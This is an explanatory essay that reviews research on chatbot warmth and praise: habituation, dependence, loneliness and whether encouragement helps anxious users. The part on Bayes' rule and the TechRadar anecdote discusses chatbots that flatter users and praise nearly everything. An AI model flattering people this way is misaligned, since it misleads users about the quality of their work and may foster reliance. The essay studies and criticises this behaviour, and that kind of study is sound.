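Researchers have tested whether people get used to a chatbot's warmth, though not to its compliments. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make versions ranging from cold and formal to warm, humorous and apparently emotional. Participants rated how engaging each conversation was from 0 to 100.

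In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions had fallen by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold versions had risen by 0.19, which over 19 sessions gives

19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 6.8 points

So only about half of the change came from people tiring of warmth. The rest came from people growing to like a chatbot that seemed cold at first. People also preferred a moderately warm chatbot to the warmest one.

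People enjoyed the warm versions less over time but did not become less attached to them. When conversations ended, they felt sadder than people with cold versions did, by 6 points out of 100, and this sadness grew over the month. Kirk and colleagues compare this to some addictions, in which people go on wanting something they no longer much like. However, most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, and people can be sad about the end of a routine without depending on it.

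The topic of conversation affected one measure, reliance, more than the chatbot's manner did. Talking about emotional topics instead of politics raised reliance by 8.6 points, while a warm manner raised it by 2.7. Reliance included wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and acting on its advice.

Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial felt less understood as the weeks passed, while those in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial felt more understood. This may be because the effect of having someone take your side fades more slowly than the effect of jokes and displays of feeling. But that is only a guess, since the trials also used different models, topics and questions.

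Discounting would be a sensible response to a chatbot that praises nearly everything. Suppose half of a student's essays are good, and a teacher praises 90% of the good ones and 20% of the weak ones. By Bayes' rule, a compliment from the teacher raises the chance that an essay is good from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 82%

In an invented example, half of a student's essays are good, and a chatbot praises 90% of the good ones and 80% of the weak ones. An essay it praises then has only a 53% chance of being good, and one it doesn't praise has a 33% chance. A student who had learned the chatbot's habits would gain little from its praise but could be discouraged by a reply without any.

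None of these longer trials tested whether people learn to discount praise in this way. Anecdotes suggest that some do. TechRadar's *I find it sycophantic but it gives me dopamine hits* describes users who set their chatbots to be more direct because the flattery seems fake. The user quoted in the headline recognises the flattery but enjoys it anyway. People can evidently discount praise as information and still enjoy it. Fujiwara and colleagues' students similarly got some pleasure from compliments they knew were automatic.

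The evidence is weakest for the claim that people come to rely on chatbots' praise for self-worth. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) collects accounts from people who describe themselves as addicted, one of whom enjoyed "getting complimented endlessly". That person also enjoyed having company at any hour, so the compliments may not have been the main attraction. Such accounts also can't show how common the problem is.

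It is also unclear how to measure dependence. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, existing scales of AI dependence did not closely match whether people felt dependent. How often they turned to a chatbot seemed more informative than how long they stayed on it. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots but that the evidence does not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

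Heavy chatbot use is associated with loneliness and lower well-being, but may result from them. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues ran a four-week randomised experiment with 981 people. According to *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), the assigned conditions made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Similarly, in *Living with AI Companions* (2026), sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted less contact with people and lower well-being. Lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot, so neither correlation shows that the chatbot made them lonely.

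Researchers could test for dependence directly by giving people either compliments or neutral comments on their work for several weeks, then stopping the compliments for half of those who had been getting them. If that half's self-esteem fell below where it had started, they had probably come to rely on the praise. If it only returned to its starting point, the praise had raised it temporarily.

### Encouragement for anxious or lonely users

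Some people may need encouragement more than an accurate assessment. Lee points out that a chatbot that starts by arguing with someone on a bad day could be correct but cruel. There is also some evidence that chatbots help people in distress. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a meta-analysis of research on adolescents and young adults, found that chatbots reduced anxiety by an average of 0.37 standard deviations across 18 studies (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.58), though results varied widely.

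This doesn't show that encouragement was responsible. Many mental-health chatbots teach techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, such as questioning anxious thoughts, which is closer to challenge than to praise. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* rates the evidence as stronger for structured therapeutic chatbots than for chatbots that mainly offer company.

Studies of companion chatbots offer some evidence that warmth helps. In *Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety*, new users of a chatbot called Luda Lee were less lonely after two weeks and less socially anxious after four. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* pooled ten studies that measured loneliness in older people, and none found that it got worse. But these results compare people before and after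 they used a chatbot, and people who try one when they feel especially lonely might have felt better later without it.

Kirk and colleagues' randomised trial found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health after four weeks. But its participants represented the general public, and many had little loneliness or anxiety to relieve, so the average could fail to show a benefit limited to isolated people.

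Users' satisfaction doesn't answer the question either. In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) analysed 500 conversations between students and AI tools, many of which were designed to teach through hints and questions. Students often just tried to get the answer. In a separate dataset with ratings of individual replies, students' satisfaction did not correlate with how well the conversations served their teaching purpose. Kobler and colleagues argue that students mistake an easy conversation for a good understanding of the subject. The study did not measure what students learned, though, so the satisfied students may still have learned something.

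An anxious student could enjoy a chatbot's encouragement and keep avoiding their essays. To find out whether the encouragement helped, researchers would need to count the essays the student started and handed in, as well as their visits to the chatbot.
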